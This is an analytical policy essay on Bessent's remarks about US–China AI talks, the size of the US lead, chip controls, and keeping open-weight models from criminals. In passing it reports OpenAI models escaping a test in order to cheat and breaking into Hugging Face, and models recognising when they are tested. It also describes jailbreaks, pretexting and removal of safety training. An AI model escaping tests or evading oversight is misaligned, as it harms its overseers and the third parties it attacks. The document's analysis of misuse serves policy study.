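Bessent hinted at his reasoning the next morning, in an interview that CNBC (2026) transcribed. He said he tries to put himself in his Chinese counterpart's seat, and he listed what he thinks the Chinese "revere" in the United States: its military, economy, currency, energy and innovation. His list implies that Beijing takes strong countries seriously. He did not say what Beijing hoped to get out of the AI talks.

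In May, Bessent doubted that the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if the Chinese were "this far ahead of us", according to CNBC's transcript. Lawder reported this as a doubt that there would be any discussions if China were leading. Bessent's claim was narrower, since he did not rule out different talks under a large Chinese lead and did not address a small one.

His June explanation is also hard to reconcile with his claim that there would be no talks if China led. If being behind makes a country want to talk, a Chinese lead would make Washington eager and Beijing reluctant. But the United States was ahead in 2026 and was still willing to talk, and by some accounts it was keener than China. A Chinese lead would rule out talks only if China behaved differently as leader than the United States does. Bessent may well believe it would, but his argument would then depend more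 on his view of China than on the effect of having a lead.

Earlier in the May interview, Bessent had applied a different rule to trade. When Kernen asked who had the upper hand, he answered that "the deficit country always has a stronger position". The United States buys more from China than it sells there, so China would lose more sales if trade stopped. This is compatible with what he said about AI, because a trade deficit is not a technological lag. Both remarks could rest on the idea that the stronger side is the one the other needs more.

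That idea does not automatically favour the leader in AI. The United States sells advanced chips and China buys them, so the trade rule applied literally would give China the stronger bargaining position. Which side is actually stronger depends on how easily each could do without the other. The American lead helps in a negotiation if it gives the United States something China wants and can't readily get elsewhere.

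### How far ahead the United States was

The best measurement of the US lead available at the time of the May interview came from the US government. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI gave the models nine sets of tasks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a technique from exam design called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

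$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

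On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The two models were almost level in competition mathematics, but DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on rewriting software in another programming language, and an estimated 32 per cent against 71 on hacking challenges.

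DeepSeek's own results had shown V4 roughly level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. CAISI does belong to the Commerce Department, which also decides on chip sales to China, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that keeps its own index of model capabilities, reached a similar estimate, finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

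Other measurements suggested the lead was tiny. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) quoted the index's conclusions that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". Yet Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

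The size of a percentage gap between models depends on the test. If the best models all score above 90 per cent, their scores differ by less than 10 points, even if the models differ much more on harder work. CAISI's mathematics results show almost no American lead, while its hacking results show a very large one.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains a problem specific to measuring the gap in months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the next weaker American model overstates the delay, and comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. Differences of a month or two between published estimates may come from the choice of method.

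With those cautions, the lead seems to have shrunk over the summer. On 16 June the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall ability to an American model from December 2025, about six months earlier, and its hacking ability to one from February 2026, about four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best models. In a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21.4 per cent, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

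On the day of Bessent's Economic Club speech, Axios called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). But Bessent told CNBC the next morning that American companies were "by far in the lead". In his May interview he had spoken of two AI superpowers, but now he described only one, with China "next" and France "a distant third".

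The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell to 6 per cent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found to be better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But it scored only 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

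Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had little commercial reason to exaggerate its rival's abilities. The finding doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos at building these attacks, or that it matched Mythos overall.

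By 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but two weeks later an independent ranking also suggested that the gap had narrowed. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that the model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Franzen expected it to become the world's best open-weight model, though not necessarily the best model overall.

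The direction was less clear by the end of November. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). The American government had no recent figure to compare this with, since NIST's list of publications by CAISI, which is part of NIST, showed no assessment of a Chinese model newer than GLM-5.3.

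Bessent was therefore right that the United States led in May, and it probably still led in December. "Substantially behind" was a fair description of an eight-month delay, but less so of a delay of four to six months. In his June interview, Bessent also gave a reason to expect the lead to grow, saying that models "start working to train themselves", so a leader who keeps going becomes very hard to catch. But the measured lead shrank over the next four months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) said in August that American companies had a "commanding resource lead" and yet "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". The effect Bessent described could still appear later, and American companies' most advanced internal models may already be further ahead than their released ones.

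### Whether the lead explains the talks

According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States stayed ahead while official AI talks with China started, stopped and started again, so its lead can't explain why they resumed in 2026. The 2024 meeting in Geneva achieved little, even though the US lead, by Stanford's figures, was much larger in 2023 than in 2026. The change that spring was in Washington, where officials who had dismissed AI safety became alarmed about Mythos.

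A weaker version of Bessent's claim could still be true. The lead could be necessary for talks but not sufficient, and he said only that it made discussions possible. This is hard to test because nobody has been able to observe what Beijing does when it is clearly ahead. The nearest case is February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model. There were no talks then either, but Trump's officials did not want any, so we can't infer from this case whether China was willing.

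The history of nuclear weapons suggests that his claim does not hold as a general rule. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. The comparison is imperfect, because missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities and many other things had changed by 1972.

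The months after the summit provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. The gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed on several measures between May and October, but in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the size of the US lead strongly affected Beijing's willingness to talk, Beijing might have become harder to deal with. Six months is a short time, however, and the United States probably never lost the lead.

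China's stated reasons for talking do not include being behind the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May that "as two leading AI powers" the countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He said this would serve human progress and the common welfare, according to Seth. No foreign ministry would announce that it was negotiating out of weakness, so his statement is poor evidence of China's private motives.

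It does fit Gewirtz's recollection that other countries' expectations helped bring China to the earlier talks. Beijing may like the talks partly because they treat China as one of two leading powers. If so, it probably preferred Bessent's phrase "two AI superpowers" to his remarks about who was ahead.

Few analysts have addressed Bessent's argument directly, but several have relevant views. McGuire comes closest to agreeing, since he expects China to use the talks to seek help in catching up. Sullivan's remark about Chinese officials suspecting a trap suggests that a lead hinders talks, because the suspicion is easier to understand when the proposal comes from a country that already has the capability. Mallaby regards the chip controls that protect the lead as an obstacle. The lead hardly matters for the exchange of safety methods that MacCarthy and Schonander propose.

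### An illustration of what a lead changes

A simple example helps show when Bessent's reasoning works. Suppose an agreement benefits each government by reducing attacks by criminals and terrorists, but also harms it by requiring it to reveal information about its models and weaknesses. Each government signs if its gain is larger than its loss. The country that is ahead has more to give away, so its loss is larger.

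| Illustrative case | United States (gain − loss) | China (gain − loss) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ahead | 4 − 3 = +1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | Both agree |
| US much further ahead | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 0.5 = +3.5 | US refuses |
| China ahead | 4 − 1 = +3 | 4 − 3 = +1 | Both agree |
| US ahead, China gains less from fewer attacks | 4 − 3 = +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Both agree |
| China ahead, China gains less from fewer attacks | 4 − 1 = +3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | China refuses |

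The US lead lowers China's loss from revealing information, which supports Bessent's view that being behind makes Beijing more willing to talk. But it raises the loss for the United States, and if the lead grows enough, Washington walks away. China could keep the Americans interested by offering something else worth more than 1, and it could offer up to 3.5 without ending up worse off. The safety agreement would then become a bargain over trade or chips.

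If China led instead of the United States, both countries would still benefit from talks. The talks would fail only if China also gained less from preventing attacks. Bessent's claim about what would happen if China led therefore depends on how much Beijing cares about hackers and terrorists using AI. Sheehan's contacts disagreed about how seriously Chinese officials took Mythos, but Chinese companies also use Linux and the other widely shared software in which it found flaws, so China has a lot to protect from attacks.

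The governments can also reduce the loss by choosing carefully what to share. A warning that criminals are exploiting a flaw in common software reveals much less than an explanation of how a company trained its model. Two countries could exchange such warnings even if one was far ahead.

### The chips behind the lead

Export controls are Washington's most direct way of protecting the lead. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and more to test new ideas and serve customers. A company with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and waits longer for the results. The controls can't take away its researchers or the methods it has already learned, so they are better at slowing a rival than at stopping one. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese developers as adapting by working more efficiently, perhaps with some loss of performance, while American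 companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance.

The chip at issue in May was the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful. On the day of the interview, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy it, but none had received any. The H200 is capable enough that CAISI used it, along with newer Nvidia chips, to run DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 in its tests. Selling it gives Chinese developers more computing power. The argument for selling is that it earns money for an American company and may keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while the United States holds back the better chips.

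On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and he credited Trump's "very firm line" for that. He also described "a paucity of orders" for the chip as the Chinese tried to build their own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

If Chinese companies are not buying the chips they are allowed to buy, those chips give Washington little to bargain with. The shortage of orders also matters to Bessent's rule that customers have the stronger position, because a seller has less influence over a customer who is trying to leave. China may still want chips more advanced than the H200, but offering access to them would be a bigger concession and would do more damage to the US lead.

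The Commerce Department tightened the rules on 16 November, four days before that interview. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power over the internet, which a ban on shipping chips to China does not by itself prevent. Bessent said that this remote access "has been curtailed", and played down the differences he had earlier voiced with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. The effect on Chinese models will take time to show, because developers had already done the computing for the models they released that autumn.

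Bessent says China talks because the United States leads, but the chip controls that help preserve that lead were also China's main complaint in Geneva. If Beijing comes mainly in the hope of loosening them, then he is right about why it talks, but the talks are less useful for safety. Beijing would also have less reason to continue once it became convinced that the controls were staying. Greer said chip controls were not a major topic in May, which is evidence against this motive, at least for that summit.

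### Warnings about China getting ahead

In his June speech, Bessent called China getting ahead "the biggest risk to AI" and ranked it above concerns about safety or jobs, according to Seth. He went further in early September at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. If China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", he said, and there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

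A government can hold this view and still share some safety practices. Telling China about a criminal group's attack does not help Chinese companies build better models. Other practices are harder to separate from progress in AI. A good test of hacking ability also shows a developer where its model is weak, and methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. An official who thinks a Chinese lead is the worst possible outcome would want to share warnings about attacks but be very careful with tests and training methods like these. Bessent has not said which practices he would share.

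His warnings are much harder to reconcile with precautions that slow American companies. If nothing matters more than staying ahead, the United States could accept a delay for safety testing only if it barely reduced the American lead, or if China accepted the same delay and Washington could verify China's compliance.

The warnings could also make Beijing less willing to talk. Bessent was addressing business leaders and conservative voters, but Chinese officials can read the same reports. They would learn that the American official in charge of the AI dialogue thinks the talks depend on China being behind and intends to keep China there. He also told CNBC that a leader in AI may soon become almost impossible to catch, which gives China a reason to hurry. Any Chinese official who already suspected that American safety proposals were a trap would find support in these remarks.

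## The plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors without stifling innovation

Bessent's aim for the protocol was easier to accept than most AI topics the two countries could have discussed. Criminals who break into banks and hospitals are a problem for both governments, and both economies run on much of the same software. The aim also didn't involve restricting either government's own hackers, soldiers or spies, so neither side would have to give up a weapon or admit to having one.

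China's commerce ministry later described the danger in very similar terms. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export limits on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code. In answers published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said that such tools could threaten national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained them. Beijing evidently shared the worry behind Bessent's protocol, though this doesn't mean it had accepted the protocol itself.

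Bessent plainly used "non-state actors" to mean criminals and terrorists, but the term also literally covers Anthropic, the banks that the Treasury was helping and students who use chatbots. A working rule would have to distinguish a criminal from a hospital's security team, even though both may ask a model to find the same flaw in the same program.

A useful protocol would have to address the ways a criminal group could gain a model's abilities. The group could steal the weights, use a company's service, download an open-weight model, or obtain a model trained on another model's answers.

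### Theft, paid access and copying

A thief could get a closed model's weights by breaking into the developer's servers or bribing an employee. With enough computing power, the thief could then run the model without the developer watching. The obvious shared practice is to set security standards that let few people access the weights and require alarms on large outgoing transfers and background checks on staff. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese officials and technology companies had discussed treating the theft or leaking of advanced models as a possible national security offence.

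Such standards would work better against criminals than against governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but adds that a state that has stolen secrets could keep them from spreading further. So a protocol might keep stolen weights away from criminals even if it didn't prevent the original theft. The two governments would probably share only general standards, since details of how a company guards its weights would help the other side's spies.

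Paying for access to a model is much easier than stealing one. Lawfare describes an attacker with little expertise who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models, and met very little resistance after framing the requests the right way. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 per cent more often than any other model, according to Transmit Security, which also sells security products. The figure suggests that many criminals choose whatever is convenient, though it counts mentions rather than attacks, and ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot.

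Companies can check who their customers are before unlocking the most dangerous functions, monitor use, and ban offenders. The two governments could also warn each other about particular groups, so that a gang banned in one country couldn't simply open an account in the other. These measures don't reliably catch a customer with a stolen identity or a harmless-sounding story, and stricter filters that catch more attackers also turn away more defenders.

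Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes money and skilled staff, so a company is more likely to do it than a gang. But the company may then publish its model for anyone to download, including the non-state actors Bessent wants to keep from having powerful models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table".

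Developers can look for groups of accounts that send unusual volumes of questions, and can tell each other what to look for. But a single question asked for distillation looks like any other, and Beijing would be reluctant to help police its leading companies because of an American accusation. Stopping the practice might also achieve less than Washington hoped. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive whose employer had good reason to blame distillation, doubted that it could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also thought people overstated its importance.

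Warnings between governments could help with all of these routes. In September the United States proposed a system for sending them, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A prompt warning gives defenders time to patch their systems or close accounts, but it can't recover stolen weights.

### The conflict with open-weight release

Downloading an open-weight model requires no theft or deception. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights. It also found that other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

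Open-weight models are the hardest problem for Bessent's plan. If "these models" includes them, his rule conflicts with the way many of China's leading companies release their work, because anyone, including criminals, can download a published model. If it doesn't include them, the protocol would guard the closed American models while similar abilities became free to download some months later.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, a shorter delay than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. They were also cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

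Then in July, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step corporate network takeover that Mythos had been the first to finish that spring. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to CAISI. Both results apply only to weakly protected networks, but many small businesses have networks like that.

Most of the practices that work for closed models fail once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and it carries extra weight because Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Customer checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of how people use a model all depend on users reaching the model through its developer. After release, only the model's safety training still applies, and users can remove that with further training. In one case, researchers used as few as ten unrelated examples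 to retrain a model and undo the effects of a leading method for making models forget dangerous knowledge.

Once a skilled team has stripped the safeguards from a model and posted the result, attackers without that skill can download it. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by what an expert could get it to do, and would consider it dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model.

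They consider leaving hazardous material out of the training data the most durable defence, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. The defence is incomplete, since a user can still supply the missing information in a document. It is probably also harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model that is very good at reading code will also be good at finding mistakes in it.

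Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how much a willing developer could do. The company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding vulnerabilities and needed more safeguards. It published the weights two weeks later, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners had access in the meantime. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a Concordia researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

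Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. The refusals also proved weak. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic is a competitor, but its result matches AISI's experience that safeguards barely hindered testing of earlier Chinese models.

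There is much less evidence about actual crime. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Some told it that they wanted to protect their company from attack. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks wasn't "that good right now", and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

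*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) points out that incident reports also rarely identify the model that criminals used. If they downloaded the model, no company could look it up. So although criminals clearly wanted open-weight models in 2026 and could get useful work out of them, nobody could say how much additional crime resulted.

### Why developers and Beijing want openness

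Defenders use these models too. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days, according to Uren.

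Tse and colleagues add that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, and that poorer countries can adapt one to their own languages. Z.ai's Zixuan Li gave a more commercial reason, telling ChinaTalk that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Foreign customers who hesitate to send data to a Chinese company may be willing to run its model themselves. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users while training their next models. Users of open-weight models can supply their own computing power.

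Chinese officials present openness as a public good. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who concluded that Xi had settled the matter in favour of open weights, and thinks Beijing wants both openness and security but has not decided how to balance them.

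The October export proposal has the same tension. It would restrict the export of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, but the ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases, issued almost as soon as a company files. It isn't clear whether a model like GLM-5.3, which is open-weight and very good at finding vulnerabilities, would be restricted or licensed automatically.

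According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, the proposal covers large models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, models with more than two trillion parameters, and models among the world's ten most capable. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that the two companies had completed registration within a week and could go on releasing models openly. The rules leave out access through apps and online services, so they would not stop criminals from using models that way. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so.

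In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not support a ban. It would mostly affect people who obey it, such as an American hospital that uses GLM-5.2 to check its software, and would not stop a criminal group abroad from keeping its copy.

A protocol could more realistically aim for delay. The two governments could agree on tests for dangerous hacking ability and run them on models with their safeguards removed. Developers would then withhold the weights of any model that scored too high until defenders had fixed the worst flaws. Tse and colleagues propose a similar approach for individual developers, with full release for low-risk models, staged or restricted release for riskier ones, and no release for models that cross certain red lines. At least one leading Chinese company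 has therefore endorsed the principle that some models should stay closed.

OpenAI has used a similar test on its own open-weight models. It retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the burden of a joint rule would fall mainly on China, since the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Bessent also said the aim was to make sure non-state actors don't get hold of the models, and a delay only means they get them later.

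### The "highest performance calculus"

Bessent wanted the most innovation together with the highest level of safety. A government can have both only if a single policy happens to be the best for each. Otherwise it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. If $I(x)$ is the innovation that results from policy $x$ and $S(x)$ is the safety, the government is choosing the policy that maximizes

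$$I(x) + \lambda S(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of innovation it would sacrifice for one more unit of safety. Bessent gave no value for $\lambda$ and no way to measure either quantity, so two officials could apply his standard to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

Bessent's standard does rule out waste, such as two agencies running the same safety test one after the other when one test would do. But it doesn't help in judging a policy that makes models safer and also slows companies down.

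If developers had to give testers every new frontier model 30 days before release, the benefits and drawbacks would depend on whether the model was closed or open-weight.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | A month without sales of the new model | A month without new users, but less direct revenue to lose |
| Cost to defenders | Most wait a month for a better tool | The same, including those who must keep data on their own machines |
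| Benefit if testers find weak safeguards | The developer fixes them before anyone exploits them | The developer fixes them while it still controls every copy |
| Benefit if testers find a dangerous ability | The developer limits who can use it | The developer delays or withholds the weights |

The test is more useful for open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake after release. For either kind, a clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Tse and colleagues note.

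The delay would also shorten a U.S. lead of four to seven months by about one month if only American companies had to wait. Every release would come a month late, but the delays would not add up, because developers can work on their next model during the test. If Chinese companies waited as well, the lead would stay the same, which is a good argument for a joint rule, even for an official as concerned about the lead as Bessent.

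Estimating the benefits in dollars is harder. Suppose the delay costs a company $100 million and the test has a 2 per cent chance of preventing an attack that would cost $10 billion. The expected benefit is $200 million, so the test is worth it. If the chance is half a per cent, the expected benefit is $50 million, less than the cost of the delay. Nobody knows the real probability, so the word "calculus" implies more precision than is possible.

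The value of a delay depends on how the time is used as well as on its length. Z.ai's two-week delay did not produce safeguards that could withstand simple attacks. During Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. A 30-day test would be much more valuable if hospitals, banks and software maintainers could use the model during that time to find and patch flaws.

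In May the American government had nothing this formal. Bessent described to CNBC a voluntary consultation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about new releases and patching vulnerabilities. He mentioned no licence, deadline or penalty, and did not say whether officials had tested any of the models or whether a company had changed its plans at their request.

Voluntary consultation hardly slows companies down, so it easily met the condition of not stifling innovation. It was a weaker basis for an agreement with China, because Washington could tell Beijing what three companies were currently willing to do, but under a purely voluntary arrangement it couldn't promise that they would continue or that a fourth would join them. In June, the government showed that it could also compel companies when it issued an export-control order against Anthropic.

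In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China thought that Chinese officials had noticed how Washington worked with its companies to control dangerous models and wanted a similar ability. Chinese companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Bessent was trying to avoid much the same objection at home.

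### Whether the aim was too narrow

Bessent's remarks on the protocol did not mention autonomous weapons or unexpected behaviour by AI models, both of which were on the agenda The Decoder reported before the summit. People who want more from the talks have mostly proposed their own agendas instead of answering him directly, but their proposals cover much that his aim leaves out.

The plan's omissions include accidents. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, which they had escaped in order to cheat. No criminal had obtained a model, so neither customer checks nor any rule about who may download models would have helped.

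A bigger omission, for those who worry about it, is the risk of humans losing control of much more capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, with each able to verify the other's compliance. On that view, the main danger comes from what the two countries are building themselves, whereas Bessent's aim assumes that the models are acceptable in the right hands.

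His aim also leaves out attacks by governments. OODA Loop reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-linked hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, mostly open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. A protocol about non-state actors would do little to protect American companies from these groups.

The reply is that agreement can start with a narrow aim. MacCarthy and Schonander's argument for beginning with precautions that each side already favours supports this, as does the single sentence on nuclear weapons that took more than a year to negotiate. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also see safety talks as worthwhile for what Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Talks can provide that benefit even if they produce no agreement.

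The reply is convincing for state hacking, because neither government would readily give it up or could easily verify that the other had. It is less convincing for accidents, because a government that warns its rival about an escaped model gives away little, and both countries benefit if the warning arrives in time.

Beijing did not rule out talking about loss of control either. Xi called in July for better measures to guard against it, and the commerce ministry named it in October as a subject for dialogue with other countries. Chinese officials use "control" in a broader sense than American safety researchers do, so the two sides might not have meant the same thing. But Bessent could have tried a wider agenda without much risk, and by September, according to Axios, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

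The narrow aim may still be hard to achieve. The talks excluded accidents and state hacking, but open-weight models remained within their scope. A serious attempt to keep those models from criminals would require China to restrict how its most successful AI companies release their work.

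## From the summit's close to August 2026: what the two governments confirmed

China first confirmed part of what Bessent had told CNBC five days later, on 19 May, when its foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The ministry did not mention a protocol or non-state actors, and the White House left AI out of its fact sheet on the summit's results.

### The first official accounts

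China published its account of the first Xi–Trump meeting at 3 p.m. on 14 May, about 45 minutes after Bessent recorded his interview. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) does not mention AI. Xi called for more exchanges on trade, health, agriculture, tourism, personal contacts and law enforcement, and the presidents discussed the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea. He Lifeng attended, as did Cai Qi, who was later rumoured to be a possible head of China's AI delegation. No journalist asked about AI at the ministry's regular press conference on 14 May.

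Trump told reporters on Air Force One the next day, on the way to Anchorage, that he and Xi had discussed the subject. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026) dates the exchange to 3 p.m. on 15 May. "We're leading by a lot, but they're second and they're very strong", he said, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

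A reporter asked what kind of guardrails. Trump answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." No standard set exists, so it was unclear which ones he meant. When the reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said, "Could be, yeah."

Trump agreed with Bessent that the United States was ahead, but did not give this as the reason for the talks. He was also less definite about what would follow, moving from "possibly" to "we probably will" and then "We're going to work together". He did not mention a formal dialogue, a protocol or non-state actors in his remarks on AI. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that nobody had signed anything on AI.

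Trump's comments on hacking help explain why Bessent limited his aim to non-state actors. Trump told reporters that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too", Trump said. He did not mention either president offering to stop, and a protocol about criminals would not require either government to do so.

In Beijing the same day, the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi asked the foreign ministry whether the talks had produced any results on AI. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied only that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*. His answer is weak evidence that Beijing disagreed with Bessent, because he was just as vague about Boeing jets, American oil and rare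 earths. According to the White House, China still went ahead with the Boeing purchase.

The omission of AI from Wang Yi's briefing late that night is harder to dismiss, because the foreign minister was explaining the summit's results at length. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers the new boards of trade and investment, tariff cuts, market access for farm products and a plan to bring 50,000 young Americans to China. Wang also listed fields for more exchanges between the two countries, from military relations to tourism, but did not include AI.

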